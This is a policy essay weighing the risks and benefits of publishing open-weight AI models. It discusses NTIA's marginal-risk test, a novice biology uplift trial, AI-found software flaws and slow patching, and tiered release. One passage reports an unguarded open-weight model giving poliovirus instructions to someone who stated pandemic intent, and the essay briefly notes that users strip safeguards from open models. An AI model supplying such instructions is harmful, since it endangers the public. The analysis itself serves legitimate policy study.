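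President Biden asked for a study of these questions in October 2023. The result was NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration report that BIS cited in the AI Diffusion Rule. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if the developer kept them private.
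- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
- The risk comes from models that developers have yet to publish, since a restriction can do little about weights already in circulation.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By that measure, the release added very little to what was already available, even though the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

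A developer can misuse this reasoning. If every developer compares its model with the last one, and each new model adds only 2 successes in 100, ten releases add 20, although none looked dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns about this and recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more.

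NTIA found the evidence inconclusive and advised the government to collect more, track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and stay ready to act. It also saw a problem with waiting, because the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after the model's release. Outside groups have since measured the lag at a few months. A federal testing center has assessed GLM-5.3, but only after Zhipu had published the weights. The Trump administration has apparently left open models out of its voluntary reviews, giving up one way to get the evidence before a model's release.

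### A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory

MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model gave him instructions. This is alarming but weak evidence of danger, because the instructions might be wrong and a beginner might be unable to follow correct ones.

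Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what beginners could do with AI's help. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 participants AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet.

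Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Members of the AI group also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

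So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

The trial included only hosted models, none of them open-weight. Participants used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. They also had access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. The trial is still relevant to open weights because participants used the models without safety classifiers, filters that users of an open-weight model can also leave off. On OpenAI's own biology test, the leading open-weight models that summer also came close to its best closed model.

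The results are reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. They are much weaker evidence about the open-weight models of December 2026, which match closed models released more than a year after the trial began, or about what a trained biologist could do with one of these models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. However, they supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

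### Software flaws and the race to fix them

AI's effect on software security is easier to see because researchers keep public records of flaws. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026 (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). By mid-November 2026, the organizations that catalog software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones that year, over twice the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with AI's help (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, 2026).

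Attackers have used few of the flaws that people have found with AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who made the count, concludes that for now AI is more likely to help defenders than attackers.

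His sample probably understates the harm from AI, because it includes only reported flaws and so misses any that criminals use AI to find and then keep secret. Even if attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, the number they exploit rises as the total grows. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

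Even a defender's discovery can help attackers, who can study the announcement and the fix. In early 2026 an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a security company. Within four days of the public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within the week. A customer that installed the fix 30 days after the disclosure would have been exposed to the first group for at least 26 days.

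Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 of them to the programs' maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, or 12 percent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed. Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so both have a stake in these numbers, but fixes lag far behind reports by either count.

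One reason is that people still have to check what the models find. Another is that AI can't yet repair flaws reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved.

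If an American laboratory wanted to publish its best model as open weights, and that model had strong hacking abilities, a US ban might give defenders five to seven more months. Anthropic launched its scanning project in April. Even if maintainers made all 629 fixes in the seven months after that, they averaged only 90 a month, and at that pace the other 4,458 flaws would take about four years to fix. A few months would still help, because maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but a delay alone would leave most of the list unfixed.

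Most of this evidence comes from hosted models. It shows how AI is changing software security, but it does not measure how much risk open weights add.

### What publication makes permanent

A developer can't recall published weights. It can release a repaired version, but only people who choose to install it will have the fix, and an attacker has no reason to. Users can remove the built-in safeguards on purpose, and ordinary customization sometimes weakens them by accident. There may also be no central host to receive a takedown order. Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model in 2023 through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers.

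Published encryption code, like published model weights, can't be recalled. Nobody could have withdrawn PGP after it reached Usenet in 1991, even if releasing it had been a mistake. But the spread of encryption made most of its users safer. A lawyer who encrypts her email protects herself and her clients without making it easier to rob anyone else. Criminals got the same protection, which made investigators' work harder, but most people who use encryption to shop, bank or send messages aren't hiding crimes.

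Like most people who use encryption, most people who download AI models are not criminals. The difference is that one attacker with a capable model can injure thousands of people who never used it, so the overall result can be bad even if the large majority of users are honest.

A published model can also become more dangerous after its release, when users train it further or connect it to new tools, whereas an encryption program still does the same job ten years later. A developer who tests a model before publication therefore has to estimate what it could do after such changes, which is harder than measuring what it does now.

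| | Can the publisher withdraw it? | Who has to install a fix? | Who is affected when more people get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | Yes | The developer, once for everyone | Users, and third parties if someone gets past the safeguards |
| Published model weights | No | Each user | Users, and third parties if someone misuses it |
| Published encryption code | No | Each user | Mainly users, whom it protects, and investigators, who lose information |

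A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Waiting keeps both choices available but forgoes whatever good the open weights would have done in the meantime. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, first letting selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offering it as a hosted service, and finally publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of good practice, but three of them work for Zhipu.

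### What people gain from open weights

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives deceptive answers may need to examine its internal calculations, which a hosted service normally doesn't show. Even with open weights, researchers can't repeat the training from the beginning without the training data and code.

Privacy is the clearest benefit of open-weight models for many organizations. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can summarize patient records without sending them to an AI company. The hospital also decides when to change the model. Companies that build products on AI told CDT that frequent changes to hosted models made it hard to keep their own products stable. In June 2026, Fable 5's users lost the model entirely. Users can also adapt an open model to a language or profession that the large laboratories neglect.

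Security teams have reason to want open weights. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic divides its customers for security work into three tiers of access. A defender therefore needs the company's approval to use its strongest tools. A small hospital's technicians may not get that approval, or may not be allowed to send their code to an outside company, but they can start work at once with an open-weight model.

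Supporters of restrictions reply that society can get some of these benefits in other ways. Just Security suggests outside audits and giving vetted researchers access to the riskier models. These measures would work reasonably well for independent study, but they would not give the hospital privacy or control, which depend on having the weights on its own machines.

### Moving the risk elsewhere

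Opponents of a ban argue that it would move the risk instead of reducing it. An American company that lost access to domestic open models might switch to a foreign one, which could contain a backdoor for spies. Or it might rely on one of a few hosted services, where a single failure could affect thousands of companies at once.

The encryption controls moved risk in a similar way when they left Americans with weaker software.

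MacCarthy compares the complaint that a ban would restrict only law-abiding people to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He writes that governments ban guns anyway and that the public is safer for it.

A gun ban that stops only careless and impulsive people still protects the people they would have shot. Encryption controls also worked best on people who made little effort to get around them, but they left those same people without the protection of strong encryption. Restricting a model with strong hacking abilities would be more like the gun ban, because keeping it from an unskilled extortionist protects his victims. The restriction would not stop a skilled group abroad, and defenders without approved access to a hosted model would lose a tool.

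How much a ban on open-weight models would hurt defenders depends on which models they use now. Anthropic's large-scale search for flaws used its own Claude models, which such a ban would not affect. Nobody appears to have measured how many defenders depend on open-weight models because they cannot use hosted ones.

### Why the answer may differ by capability

Officials could not separate good uses of encryption from bad ones by looking at the software, because the same 128-bit program could protect a bank or a drug dealer. They tried sorting customers instead, using lists of approved industries and countries, but gave that up in 1999. AI models differ in what they can do, so a government could base its rules on their abilities.

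| Ability | Main harm from misuse | Can defenders use the same ability? | What open weights probably add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarizing | Usually small | They seldom need to | Mostly benefits |
| Producing realistic fake text and images | Fraud and manipulation | To some extent | Output without the labels that hosted services can attach |
| Finding software flaws | Break-ins and theft | Yes, but fixes are slow | Little if an equal open model exists, more if the model is well ahead |
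| Helping to make dangerous viruses | Possibly mass death | Only partly, since vaccines and treatments take time | Little for beginners in 2025, unknown for current models and for experts |

The decision to publish or restrict a model should depend on what that model can do. A hospital's need for a private way to summarize records doesn't justify publishing a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, nor does the danger of that model justify restricting one that only summarizes records.

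Tse and colleagues propose three levels of release. A developer would publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even after someone modifies the model. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer would release the model in stages or only to approved users. If the model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons, the developer would withhold it. A model could move between levels as defenses change. For example, if maintainers learned to fix software flaws in days, a model that finds such flaws would be less dangerous to publish.

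One file of weights usually contains many abilities, so a developer can't publish the weights for translation and keep back those for hacking. It can leave material on dangerous biology out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable protections because a model can't output information it never learned. Even then, someone could supply the missing information while using the model. Filtering training data is probably less useful against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good one, and developers want their models to write good programs.
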